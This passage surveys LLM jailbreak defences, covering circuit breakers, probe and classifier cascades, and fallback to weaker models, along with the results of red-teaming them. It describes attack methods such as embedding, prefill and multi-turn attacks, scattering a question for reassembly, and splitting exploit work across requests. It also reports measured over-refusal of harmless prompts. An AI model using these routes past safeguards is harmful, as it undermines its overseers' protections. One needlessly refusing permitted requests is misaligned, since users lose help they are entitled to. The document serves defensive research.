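When Zou and colleagues supplied the opening of a harmful answer, Llama 3's activations changed sharply from layer 10 onward while the model was still processing it. When the opening was disguised, Mistral 7B's activations changed only after the model had begun generating text. According to Zou and colleagues, a model under attack commonly starts on the harmful content and then switches to meaningless text before it reveals anything dangerous. The user sees this text without a refusal or an explanation.

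For *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024), the data company Scale AI arranged for experienced testers to attack the model through a chat interface. One tester reported that a single gibberish response spoiled the rest of the conversation, forcing them to restart or go back to an earlier point. Another found that a general question about what doctors do could end in gibberish once the answer mentioned disease. These are individual impressions, but they suggest that the defense can disrupt conversations in ways a refusal rate doesn't measure.

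### The original results

Zou and colleagues tested harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard benchmark, both without any attack and under nine attacks. One attack, PAIR, uses a language model to rewrite the prompt repeatedly. The embedding attack edits the vectors that represent the prompt's tokens, which requires access to the model's internals. The steering attack adds vectors that push the model away from refusing.

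| Test | Mistral 7B | With rerouting | Llama 3 8B | With rerouting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 57.8% | 4.9% | 12.4% | 1.2% |
| PAIR | 69.5% | 23.3% | 18.7% | 7.5% |
| GCG | 88.7% | 11.2% | 44.5% | 2.5% |
| Prefill | 95.0% | 4.9% | 84.9% | 3.3% |
| Embedding attack | 92.1% | 15.7% | 80.4% | 9.6% |
| Steering attack | 73.7% | 6.2% | 91.2% | 8.7% |
| Average of all ten tests | 76.7% | 9.8% | 38.1% | 3.8% |
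| MT-Bench score | 7.60 | 7.53 | 8.05 | 8.00 |
| Average of six knowledge and reasoning tests | 65.4 | 65.4 | 68.8 | 68.3 |

Harmful answers fell by 87% on Mistral and 90% on Llama, with almost no loss on the ability tests. A version of Mistral that other researchers had trained against GCG gave fewer harmful answers to GCG attacks than the rerouted model, at 7.8%, but it averaged 31.7% over the ten tests and scored only 6.00 on MT-Bench. When Zou and colleagues forced Llama to begin its response with a harmful function call, rerouting reduced compliance from 82% to 14%, and Llama's score on a general function-calling test rose slightly.

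Cygnet, a version of Llama 3 8B that combines rerouting with other methods, did better still. It gave no harmful answers in nine of the ten tests, and 7.9% of embedding attacks succeeded against it.

The rerouted Mistral performed worst against PAIR, an attack that writes fluent prompts. This was an early sign that attacks in ordinary language might be harder to stop than optimised strings of tokens.

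### Later attacks on the same models

A month after the original paper, Schwinn and Geisler (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, reran the embedding attack on both published models with better optimisation. It succeeded on 57.2% of requests against Mistral and 51.7% against Llama. When they generated 20 answers per request and counted the attack as successful if any answer was harmful, the rate was 100% for both models. The original evaluation's low success rates were partly due to a weak attack that was sensitive to its settings.

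Schwinn and Geisler's result matters less for a closed model, because an attacker needs the weights to edit embeddings. Their attack also reached 100% success on three models without circuit breakers. The result still shows that rerouting doesn't remove a model's ability to produce harmful output. It also illustrates why defences should be tested with adaptive attacks, as an October 2025 study did for twelve defences, including circuit breakers.

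The human tests are more relevant to a chat service, because the testers had no access to the model's internals. Up to three testers attempted each of 240 harmful requests. Each tester had at most 30 minutes per request and could converse with the model over several turns. The table below also includes latent adversarial training and DeRTa, two other ways of training a model to resist attacks. In the automated figures, a request counts as broken if any of six attacks succeeded, except for Cygnet, whose figure comes from the original paper.

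| Defence on Llama 3 8B | Automated attacks | Human testers |
|---|---|---|
| Representation Rerouting | 8.3% | 51.7% |
| Latent adversarial training | 10.0% | 75.4% |
| DeRTa | 68.3% | 87.9% |
| Cygnet | 0.0% | 70.4% |

Rerouting resisted human testers better than the other defenses did, but it still failed on more than half of the requests. Cygnet did better than plain rerouting against automated attacks but worse against the human testers, so the automated scores didn't predict which of the two would better resist people. Li and colleagues warn against comparing the human and automated results directly, because the testers had several turns and the automated attacks had one.

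They suggest that developers had not prepared these defences for long conversations, and Zou and colleagues had focused on single-turn ones. Several testers also saw a possible second weakness, as they thought that the rerouting reacted to particular terms. If so, training had tied it partly to the vocabulary of the harmful examples and not only to their meaning. Zou and colleagues had found something similar when they trained on one category of harm at a time. Protection in other categories depended largely on how similar those categories were to the training data.

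Automated multi-turn attacks have since confirmed the gap, and *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025) describes one as highly effective even against circuit breakers. The method may also transfer poorly to models that reason at length before answering. In *SAFEPATH*, Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2025) adapted it to an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model and found that it struggled to protect the model robustly.

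One advantage of circuit breakers is that a successful attack may yield little. *Improving Large Language Model Safety with Contrastive Representation Learning* (Simko, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2025) notes that the automatic judge often counted a strong automated attack on circuit breakers as successful, but many of the answers began to stutter and were mostly unusable.

### Refusals of harmless requests

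*JPU* (2026) still describes circuit breakers as preserving a model's usefulness on benign tasks. This holds for ability tests, but less so for benign prompts that resemble harmful ones.

Zou and colleagues measured over-refusal on 500 harmless requests from WildChat, a collection of real conversations, and found a small increase. *Breaking Circuit Breakers* (Thompson and Sklar, 2024) reports a much larger increase on OR-Bench, whose harmless prompts are meant to trigger needless refusals. *Representation Bending for Large Language Model Safety* (Yousefpour, Kim and colleagues, 2025) adds results on XSTest and on harmless prompts from WildJailbreak that look harmful. The table combines the three sets of results for Llama 3 8B and its published rerouted version, and counts every unanswered prompt as a refusal.

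| Harmless prompts | Refused by original | Refused with rerouting |
|---|---|---|
| WildChat | 2.2% | 6.2% |
| XSTest | 14.9% | 14.2% |
| WildJailbreak | 8.0% | 47.6% |
| OR-Bench | 4% | 38.5% |

XSTest shows no damage, but its prompts were in the retain set. The model refused between a third and a half of similar prompts from outside that set, so its good XSTest score is weak evidence of how it handles prompts it wasn't trained on.

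In the online discussion of *Breaking Circuit Breakers*, a co-author of the post argued that the rerouted model had shifted toward reacting to individual words. For example, it refused to help someone with Covid who could barely breathe and who asked for treatment "without breaking the law". Another participant replied that this was only a small part of the explanation, since the model also recognised harmful requests that contained no alarming words. A third doubted that refusing such oddly worded prompts was a flaw. The co-author replied that the easiest way to make a model harder to attack is to make it refuse more readily, so part of the gain in robustness may come from a lower threshold for refusal rather than better detection of harm. The co-author still considered the method a major step forward.

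The training data seems to matter a great deal. When Yousefpour and colleagues trained their own circuit breakers on different data, Llama refused only 10.8% of the WildJailbreak prompts, and average attack success was 8.6%, close to the published version's 8.0%. However, their training data included harmless prompts from WildJailbreak, so this test may favor their model much as XSTest favored the published one. On Mistral, their version refused 2.4% of the prompts, compared with 18.0% for the published version, but attack success was higher, at 19.2% compared with 11.7%.

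### Successors that separate harmful from harmless

The original losses never compare harmful activations with harmless ones. $L_s$ moves harmful activations away from their original positions, and $L_r$ holds retained ones in place. A benign input missing from the retain set can therefore move with the harmful examples it resembles. Simko and colleagues identify this lack of separation. They also point out that neither loss draws the rerouted activations together, although doing so would encourage uniform refusals.

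RepBend, developed by Yousefpour and colleagues, addresses the second problem. It rewards distance from the old harmful activations rather than a right angle to them, and it pulls the activations for unsafe prompts closer together. The average attack success rate was 3.1% on Llama and 3.2% on Mistral, compared with 8.6% and 19.2% for circuit breakers trained on the same data. But the reward for distance has no upper limit, which makes training hard to control, according to Simko and colleagues. Yousefpour and colleagues acknowledge that the results can be sensitive to the settings and that the model may still sometimes produce gibberish.

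Simko and colleagues use a triplet loss, which compares two distances:

$$\max\big(0,\ d(h_s', \bar h') - d(h_s', h_s) + m\big).$$

Here $\bar h'$ is the average of the new harmful activations and $d$ is a distance. The loss reaches zero once an activation is closer to that average than to its old position by a margin $m$, so training stops pushing it further. A corresponding term keeps harmless activations near their old positions and away from $\bar h'$. During training, an added module also searches for harmful activations that the model could treat as harmless. On Llama 3 8B, embedding attacks succeeded 5% of the time against the full method, compared with 29% against earlier methods of this kind.

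As *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention* (2025) observes, defences that retrain a model have mostly aimed to reduce harmful answers without addressing over-refusal directly. X-Boundary is an exception. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *X-Boundary*, added benign neighbours, such as a question about how methamphetamine harms the body, to the retain set. They also added a third loss,

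$$L_b = \max\big(0,\ \cos(h_{\text{refusal}}',\ h_{\text{neighbour}})\big),$$

which pushes the activations of refusals away from those of benign neighbours and their answers. They compared this with ordinary circuit breakers after training both on multi-turn attacks. Each cell gives the result for the original model, then with circuit breakers, then with X-Boundary. ActorAttack is a multi-turn attack, and PHTest is another set of harmless prompts.

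| Model | ActorAttack success | OR-Bench refusals | PHTest refusals | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 58.5%, 16.5%, 16.5% | 8.0%, 36.0%, 8.0% | 13.7%, 52.0%, 28.7% | 68.3, 67.7, 67.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 76.0%, 15.5%, 17.5% | 1.7%, 34.0%, 5.3% | 5.6%, 43.7%, 15.0% | 74.3, 74.2, 74.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 70.0%, 15.0%, 16.0% | 4.3%, 55.0%, 10.3% | 13.0%, 50.0%, 26.3% | 60.0, 59.9, 59.8 |

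Multi-turn training data removes much of the weakness that the human testers found, at least against automated attacks, but with ordinary circuit breakers it also makes the model refuse a third to a half of these harmless prompts. Scores on MMLU, a knowledge test, barely change. X-Boundary protects nearly as well with far fewer needless refusals, although on PHTest they are still at least double the original rate.

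### Rerouting compared with an explicit gate

Zou and colleagues tested a gate trained on the same two datasets. A probe read the activations for every token of the answer, and if it flagged one, the system stopped and refused. They set the threshold so that the probe falsely triggered on WildChat about as often as the rerouted model refused. Averaged over five of the tests, attacks succeeded against Mistral 14.3% of the time with the better probe and 11.2% with rerouting. For Llama the figures were 6.8% and 3.1%. The attackers did not know about the probe, so its real disadvantage may be larger.

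A probe is easier to run than rerouting because the operator can change its threshold immediately, record its score for each request and tell the user why an answer stopped. Rerouting has no threshold, so a developer who wants to make it less strict has to change the data, retrain the model and repeat the tests. It also leaves no record of when it acted. Even to count refusals, Zou and colleagues had to look for improbable text as well as the usual refusal phrases. They point out that rerouting often makes activation vectors much longer, so a probe could detect it, end the answer and show a message. Cygnet's chat interface already ended the conversation when its circuit breaker triggered. Detecting rerouting this way restores the log and the explanation, but the operator again has to calibrate a detector.

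An attacker who gets past a gate disables the whole edit, whereas rerouting is spread over the weights of 21 layers. The steering attack made the ordinary Llama 3 comply with 91.2% of harmful requests, but succeeded on only 8.7% with the rerouted version. The protection is not necessarily permanent, however. Yousefpour and colleagues found that fine-tuning on unsafe data brought harmful behaviour back in RepBend.

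The operator also can't adjust protection for one kind of harm at a time. If the adapters are still separate from the main weights, removing them restores the original model at once, but it removes their protection against every kind of harm. To give a vetted laboratory fuller answers about biology while still blocking help with fraud, the developer would have to train a second set of adapters. With CAST, an operator could do this by changing one rule.

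## Classifiers that block a request or hand it to a weaker model

Companies that serve models to the public mostly use triggers to stop an answer or have a weaker model write it, which is simpler than steering. A classifier flags the request, and the main model's weights and activations stay unchanged. This safeguard depends almost entirely on the classifier, which has to screen all traffic with little compute, rarely flag harmless requests, and withstand attempts to evade it.

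### Checking the answer together with the question

Anthropic trains its constitutional classifiers on artificial conversations generated from a constitution, here a written set of rules about which content to allow. The 2025 version had one classifier for the prompt and another for the answer. It refused 0.38% of production traffic and increased compute use by 23%.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor to the earlier design and begins with two kinds of attack that got past the old one. In a reconstruction attack, the attacker scatters pieces of a harmful question through harmless text, for example across the functions of a computer program, and asks the model to reassemble them. In an output obfuscation attack, the model disguises its answer, for example by calling chemical reagents "food flavorings", so a classifier that sees only the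 answer cannot decode it.

These attacks also make the model less capable. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74.2% of a set of hard science questions correctly, but only 49% under one attack and 32.3% under another. The gap between the two suggests that attackers could find others that reduce the model's capability less.

The remedy is an exchange classifier, which checks the prompt first, then checks the prompt and the answer so far together after each batch of tokens. It is harder to fool than the earlier pair of classifiers but takes 50% more compute, because a larger model processes the answers.

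### Why a cascade tolerates a weak first stage

To reduce compute, Cunningham and colleagues screen every exchange with a lightweight classifier and send only the suspicious ones to a classifier that needs more compute. If the first classifier flags a harmless exchange, the exchange gets a second check rather than a refusal, so the operator can set the first classifier's threshold low and accept many false positives.

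The cascade misses every attack that the first stage lets through, because the second stage checks only the requests that the first stage flags. If the first stage catches a share $t_1$ of attacks and the second catches a share $t_2$ of those, the cascade catches $t_1 t_2$ of all attacks. The first stage therefore needs high sensitivity, even if its precision is low.

In the first cascade they built, the first-stage classifier used about a third as much compute per exchange as the second-stage classifier and passed on about 10% of traffic to it. The cascade therefore used $\tfrac{1}{3} + 0.1 = 0.43$ times the compute of running the second-stage classifier on everything, and the first stage accounted for 77% of that.

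Cunningham and colleagues then replaced the first stage with a linear probe. Like CAST's gate, the probe reuses the protected model's activations, so it adds almost no computation. For a 27-billion-parameter model, they estimate that the probe needs 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier.

In the production version, the probe scores every exchange while the model is writing. When the score passes a threshold, the system sends the exchange to a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model, and combines the two scores:

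$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}.$$

Anthropic ran this system on Claude Sonnet 4.5's traffic in December 2025 as a shadow deployment, which normally means scoring real requests without acting on the scores. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the full system flagged 0.05%. Refusing everything the probe escalated would have produced about 110 times as many refusals as refusing only what the full system flagged.

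The second stage helps partly because it makes different mistakes from the first. Scores from two separate language-model classifiers agreed with each other more than the probe's scores agreed with the Haiku classifier's, so averaging the probe and Haiku scores corrects more errors. The probe also flagged more harmless scientific requests than the other classifiers, which is a reason not to let it refuse requests on its own.

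In the toy model, a first-stage threshold of 0.5 on the second number lets the soup recipe through and escalates the other three requests. The two numbers can't separate the treaty question from the disguised demand, but a second classifier that reads the full text might.

### Smoothing the probe's scores

Because the probe scores every token and a single flag is enough to stop the answer, Cunningham and colleagues train it on a running average of its scores. If $z_t$ is the score at token $t$, the average is

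$$\bar z_t = \frac{1}{16}\sum_{k=0}^{15} z_{t-k}.$$

Suppose ordinary tokens score −2, suspicious ones score 8, and the probe flags an average above zero. One suspicious token among 16 gives an average of −1.4, so at least four of the 16 must be suspicious to trigger a flag. At runtime, the probe instead uses an exponential moving average, which saves memory by blending each new score into a single stored number.

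The training labels cause another difficulty. Each label applies to a whole exchange, but a harmful exchange may begin harmlessly. If half of the exchanges with a certain opening later turn harmful, ordinary training pushes the probe toward a 50% probability of harm throughout that opening. To avoid this, Cunningham and colleagues weight each token's contribution to the loss by

$$w_t = \frac{e^{\bar z_t/\tau}}{\sum_{s} e^{\bar z_s/\tau}},$$

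where $\tau$, which they set to 1, controls how far the weight concentrates on the highest scores. In a harmful exchange, the probe then has to give a high score somewhere but can score the harmless opening low without much penalty. In a harmless exchange, a single confident false alarm receives most of the weight. Smoothing and weighting each reduced the success of attacks in a set of about 7,000 stored exchanges, and using both worked best.

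### What the attackers found

Anthropic paid outside testers to look for universal jailbreaks, meaning single strategies that work on most questions in a domain. The testers had eight target questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that gets the model to answer more than five of them in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

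| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Vulnerabilities per million attempts | Production traffic refused | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 8.9 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Cascade of two classifiers | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Cascade starting with a probe | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

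Testers found one high-risk vulnerability in the last system during an estimated 1,736 hours of attacks, but such small counts are weak evidence of which system is most robust. If attempts were independent and succeeded at the rate of the previous cascade, testers would find at most one vulnerability in 198,000 attempts about half the time. Even at the oldest system's rate, the chance would be about 12%. The protected model, some of the questions and the bounty rules also changed between tests. The evidence that the last system uses far less compute is much stronger than the evidence that it is harder to break.

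The universal jailbreak results are consistent with the table. Four attacks got the oldest system to answer all eight questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give, after an average of 27 hours' work. One attack achieved this against the exchange classifier, after 100 hours, and none did against either cascade. However, expert testers outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the first cascade, using substantial effort and automated tools.

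The cascade accounts for little of the fall in refusals from 0.38% to 0.05%, because Cunningham and colleagues' rebuilt version of the old design refused only 0.073%. The compute figure of 3.5 is a percentage of the compute used by the old safeguard, not of the compute used to run Claude. If the old safeguard still added about 23% to Claude's compute, the new one adds less than 1%.

### Gemini's probes and very long prompts

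Cunningham and colleagues compared their probes on stored exchanges of at most 20,000 tokens, but Google's Gemini accepts prompts of about a million. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind used probes on the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They found that probes trained on short prompts could fail completely on long ones. To make long attacks, they placed a harmful request before, after or among large amounts of ordinary program code.

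A probe that averages its score over the whole prompt misses such attacks because the code lowers the average. Using the highest token score instead avoids this problem, but makes false alarms more likely in a million-token prompt, since a mistakenly high score on any one token can trigger the probe.

The redesigned probe combines the two approaches. It slides a window of ten tokens along the prompt, averages the scores within each window, and keeps the highest average. For one of the probe's ten sets of learned weights, the score is

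$$\max_t\ \frac{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} a_j v_j}{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} a_j},$$

where $v_j$ is the score of token $j$ and $a_j$ is the weight the probe gives it. A short window keeps distant code from diluting a harmful passage, and averaging within the window dampens isolated spikes.

The table compares this probe with earlier designs and with Gemini 2.5 Flash instructed to classify the prompt. An attention probe uses learned weights but averages over the whole prompt.

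| Detector | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Harmless security questions flagged | Attacks rewritten as stories missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average score | 99.1% | 0.5% | 11.4% | 47.6% |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 1.7% | 13.6% | 16.8% | 14.2% |
| Attention probe | 87.9% | 0.0% | 10.1% | 43.4% |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% | 7.0% | 35.5% |
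| Sliding-window probe | 3.0% | 1.2% | 6.7% | 42.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.1% | 0.7% | 14.1% | 20.7% |

Training an attention probe directly on long prompts worked about as well as the new design but was 22 times as expensive. Kramár and colleagues also used AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly modifies programs and keeps the best ones, to try about 2,500 designs. It independently arrived at probes that take the highest score over tokens, and the best one performed about as well as the sliding-window probe.

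The linear probe with a moving average resembles the one Anthropic runs, but Anthropic's probe may not have the same false triggers. Anthropic trains its probe with the weighted loss and uses activations from every layer, a design Kramár and colleagues did not test.

To choose thresholds, they counted a false trigger on ordinary traffic as 10 times as bad as a missed attack and 25 times as bad as a false trigger on a harmless security question. This weighting makes sense when attacks are rare, but a detector can score well under it while flagging many harmless security questions, as Flash did when it flagged one in seven.

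Kramár and colleagues also combined the probe with a language model, Flash, in a cascade with two thresholds. The cascade allows prompts that score below the lower threshold, flags those above the upper one, and sends the rest to Flash. Sending 8% of prompts to Flash gave a lower weighted error than using either the probe or Flash alone, although the margins of uncertainty were wide. Anthropic's cascade, by contrast, never refuses a prompt on its probe's score alone.

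Google has used these findings to deploy probes in the public version of Gemini. But the sliding-window probe still missed 42.5% of attacks that another model had rewritten just once, and 26% of attacks spread over several turns. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks. They examined only prompts, so checking the model's answers as well might catch some of the attacks the probes missed.

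### Handing the request to a weaker model

When a detector fires, the operator can block the request or hand it to a weaker model. A false trigger harms the user less under the second option, because the user still gets the weaker model's answer instead of none.

This changes how readily the detector should fire. Suppose a request has probability $p$ of being harmful. Acting on it prevents a harm of size $H$ if it is harmful and causes a loss of size $L$ if it is not. Acting is worthwhile when $pH > (1-p)L$, which gives

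$$p > \frac{L}{L+H}.$$

If $H$ is 100 times $L$, the operator should act on any request that is more than 1% likely to be harmful. If fallback cuts $L$ to a tenth, the threshold drops to 0.1%. But fallback prevents harm only to the extent that the weaker model lacks the dangerous ability or refuses to use it, so the right fallback model can differ by subject.

Anthropic's current arrangements reflect this. The table combines the rules in Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* and *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, the second of which also covers Opus 5.5. Each cell shows the model that takes over.

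| What the classifiers detect | Fable 5 and 5.1 | Opus 5.5 | Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive cybersecurity, such as writing exploits | Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.8 |
| Biology with both beneficial and harmful uses | Opus 5 | Opus 5 | No fallback |
| Some work on developing frontier language models | An Opus model | Opus 5 | No fallback |
| Attempts to extract the model's reasoning | An Opus model | Blocked | Blocked |

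Biology questions can fall back from Fable to Opus 5 because Anthropic considers Opus 5 less capable of the long research tasks that could lead to serious harm. Offensive cybersecurity requests to Opus 5 fall back to the older Opus 4.8. The fallback for frontier model development replaced the hidden steering that Anthropic had first planned for Fable.

In Anthropic's apps, the weaker model answers in the same conversation, with a notice and a label showing which model replied. Users can turn off this switching, and a flagged conversation then pauses so they can edit the message. For developers using the API, a flagged request stops unless they have set up a fallback. A false trigger can therefore give some users a slightly worse answer and leave others with no answer.

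A false trigger can also affect later messages. The conversation stays with the weaker model until the user switches back, and the classifiers may then fire again because the original text is still in the conversation. To discourage coordinated attacks, Anthropic charges for requests that its classifiers stop before any output in some categories, including biology. It reports that these categories have the fewest false triggers.

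Ordinary tests of over-refusal miss many false triggers, because a harmless question that Opus 4.8 answers after one doesn't count as a refusal. According to Anthropic's system card, Fable 5 refused 0.49% of harmless but sensitive prompts in the web app with its classifiers and model switching active, the same rate as Opus 4.8. Anthropic reported in its launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), that the safeguards trigger in less than 5% of sessions on average. That figure isn't comparable with the 0.05% for Constitutional Classifiers++, because a session can contain many requests and Fable's classifiers cover more subjects.

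### Firing on harmless requests on purpose

Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to fire on some requests that it considers probably harmless, which it calls the safety margin. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the margin gives some protection against jailbreaks because an attack that gets only slightly past the classifier reaches requests that were unlikely to do harm.

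Within days of Fable's launch on 9 June 2026, researchers at Amazon found prompts that got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The US government responded on 12 June with export controls, and Anthropic suspended the model for everyone until 1 July. Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and it classed the bypass as an intrusion into the safety margin. It still trained a new classifier, which blocked the technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

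The margin initially covered almost all of biology, where harmful and beneficial research overlap to an unusual degree. Makers of live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to protect against, and scientists developed the blood-pressure drug captopril from components of snake venom. For the August update, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe benign uses in detail, consulted internal and external experts, and produced new training data from the revised rules. These changes cut biology fallbacks by 85%, which mainly helps people who ask about symptoms, laboratory results or schoolwork. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to Opus 5, so Fable remains unsuitable for professional drug development.

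Anthropic attributes the 85% cut to better discrimination between benign and risky requests, and reports that the new classifier still generally fires on harmful and dual-use research. A more permissive classifier could also produce such a cut. Anthropic did not report how often the classifier failed to fire when it should have, before and after the change, so readers can't tell how much of the improvement came at the expense of safety.

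The cybersecurity rules changed in September with Fable 5.1. The classifiers now let the model search for vulnerabilities in source code, which defenders usually have, but still block searches of compiled programs, which are more typical of attackers. Anthropic reports in the model's system card that the classifiers block far less defensive coding than Fable 5's did at launch, but more than Opus 5's do. Organisations whose legitimate work in cybersecurity or biology triggers the safeguards can apply for access to Mythos 5.2 through Anthropic's verification programmes.

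### Outside tests of Fable's safeguards

Fable's cybersecurity safeguards have the same two stages as Constitutional Classifiers++, a probe followed by a trained language model. In the outside tests reported in the Fable 5 system card, results differed sharply with the method of attack. One unnamed partner tried 30 publicly known jailbreaks on single requests for help with cyberattacks, and Fable 5 complied with none of the requests. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, designed its own attacks and found a jailbreak that worked on single questions within a few hours. After about two more days, it could sometimes get the model to carry out several steps of an attack, but it could not reliably get a complete attack. These results were interim, and the institute warned against using the time taken as a measure of robustness.

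Other testers had less success. A public bounty run with the security company Gray Swan drew about 100,000 attempts, which produced two jailbreaks for specific tasks and no universal one. Participants could not use the API or rewind a conversation after a block, though real attackers might do both. They were also attacking Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards, not Fable itself. A private contest on Fable drew only 2,000 submissions, none successful. The testing company Trajectory Labs also worked mostly on Opus. It exploited a vulnerability in the Firefox browser, but needed five days to adapt an existing attack to the final safeguards.

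Anthropic ran tests with an automated attacker that could rewind the conversation and had up to 400 turns to complete each of a set of short hacking tasks. It succeeded on 73% of the tasks with Opus 4.7, 57% with Opus 4.8 and 5% with Fable 5. In a separate test of exploit writing, the classifiers flagged 407 of 410 sessions, but only after an average of 27 turns. An attacker can therefore get a good deal of help before the hand-off, even when the classifiers flag almost every session.

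The tests of Fable 5.1 gave similar results. In about 74 hours, Trajectory Labs obtained no working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone, but it obtained four by splitting the work into requests that looked harmless and giving the critical steps to a weaker model. Gray Swan's automated attacker asked 200 harmful or dual-use questions and got useful information on two, both dual-use.

### Checks that depend on the account

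The detectors described so far assess the content of a conversation, but OpenAI also takes the user's recent activity into account. For some of its GPT-5.6 models, a request or answer about cybersecurity or biology can trigger an additional automated check, which delays the response and may end with a notice that the system can't show the content. If an account has recently sent many requests that the system classifies as risky, the check may temporarily run on every request from that account, including those unrelated to either subject.

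Bayes' rule shows why an account's history is useful. Suppose a certain wording is 200 times as common in harmful requests as in harmless ones. If one in 10,000 requests from ordinary accounts is harmful, a request with that wording from an ordinary account has a 2% chance of being harmful. If one in 100 requests from suspicious accounts is harmful, the same wording from one of them has a 67% chance of being harmful and deserves much closer attention.

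The same reasoning disadvantages security professionals, whose ordinary work produces many requests that look risky. OpenAI offers approved users its Trusted Access programme to reduce this friction. Anthropic has also begun using account trust signals in its safeguards for Opus 5 and 5.5, partly to reduce false triggers.

OpenAI lets users decide whether to switch to a weaker model. While the additional check is still running, a user may see an offer to retry with GPT-5.6 Luna, a faster and less capable model that doesn't use the check. A user with a harmless request can then either wait or accept a weaker answer. Anthropic's apps instead switch by default after a classifier fires.

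With GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, the user's account can also affect the main model's behaviour. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes training the model so that it can refuse a broader range of dual-use requests from users flagged as potentially high risk. Two people who send the same prompt may therefore get different answers.

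## How much capability each kind of edit costs

Handing a request to another model leaves the main model as capable as before, but editing the main model's activations can make it less capable. The loss may be general, affecting ordinary tasks unrelated to the safeguard, such as answering history questions. It may also be local, affecting harmless requests that resemble the ones the edit targets. *PatchBench* (Canesse and colleagues) measures both kinds of loss for a fixed refusal vector, CAST, AdaSteer and AlphaSteer, using the same models and the same failures.

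### How PatchBench works

The benchmark starts from 27,870 prompts in 37 public jailbreak datasets. Canesse and colleagues discarded duplicates and vague prompts, then ran the remaining 15,314 on eight open models. A safety classifier called WildGuard identified the harmful answers, and a language model compared them in pairs to rank them by harmfulness. For each model, the researchers then read the 200 most harmful answers and kept 50 confirmed failures, in which the model gave usable help with something harmful.

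The second part, PatchBench-Local, pairs each failure with 29 similar prompts written by a language model. Nineteen are harmful variants: ten paraphrases, two translations, and seven versions with altered punctuation, capitals or spelling. The other ten are benign neighbours, five similar to the original in structure and five in wording. Each model therefore receives 1,000 harmful prompts, including the originals, and 500 benign ones. In the table, the first figure is the share of harmful prompts the model refused, and the second is the share of benign neighbours it did not refuse.

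| Model | Unsteered | Fixed vector | CAST | AdaSteer | AlphaSteer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 40.1%, 98.6% | 95.6%, 66.8% | 82.5%, 82.4% | 87.9%, 84.4% | 92.5%, 94.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 32.2%, 99.2% | 89.9%, 63.2% | 67.5%, 91.4% | 77.2%, 96.0% | 73.2%, 95.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31.2%, 97.1% | 88.4%, 47.8% | 81.5%, 70.8% | 88.5%, 65.3% | 87.7%, 73.8% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 18.2%, 98.8% | 87.1%, 28.4% | 58.5%, 76.8% | 87.6%, 86.7% | 65.8%, 94.8% |

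General capability comes from MMLU, the multiple-choice knowledge test, with five solved examples before each question. The brackets show the change in percentage points.

| Model | Unsteered | Fixed vector | CAST | AdaSteer | AlphaSteer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 66.49 | 45.68 (−20.81) | 63.05 (−3.44) | 63.99 (−2.50) | 61.61 (−4.88) |
| Mistral 7B | 62.00 | 40.38 (−21.62) | 60.84 (−1.16) | 50.15 (−11.85) | 51.71 (−10.29) |
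| Llama 3.1 8B | 68.28 | 62.09 (−6.20) | 68.21 (−0.07) | 62.47 (−5.81) | 65.78 (−2.50) |
| Gemma 3 4B | 58.40 | 41.20 (−17.20) | 57.88 (−0.52) | 54.40 (−4.00) | 48.21 (−10.20) |

With the fixed vector, every model refused at least 87% of the harmful prompts, but Gemma answered only 28.4% of the benign neighbours. Mistral's MMLU score fell from 62% to 40%, so it lost more than half of its margin over the 25% expected from guessing. These losses look avoidable in some cases. On Gemma, AdaSteer stopped as many harmful prompts as the fixed vector did, and the model answered three times as many of the benign neighbours.

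### What the gate saves

CAST used the same refusal vector as the fixed edit, at the same strength, so the difference between their results comes from the gate. The next table shows how much of the fixed vector's benefit CAST kept and how much of its damage CAST avoided.

| Effect of adding the gate | Qwen2.5 3B | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain in harmful prompts refused that remained | 76% | 61% | 88% | 58% |
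| Loss on benign neighbours avoided | 49% | 78% | 47% | 69% |
| Loss on MMLU avoided | 83% | 95% | 99% | 97% |

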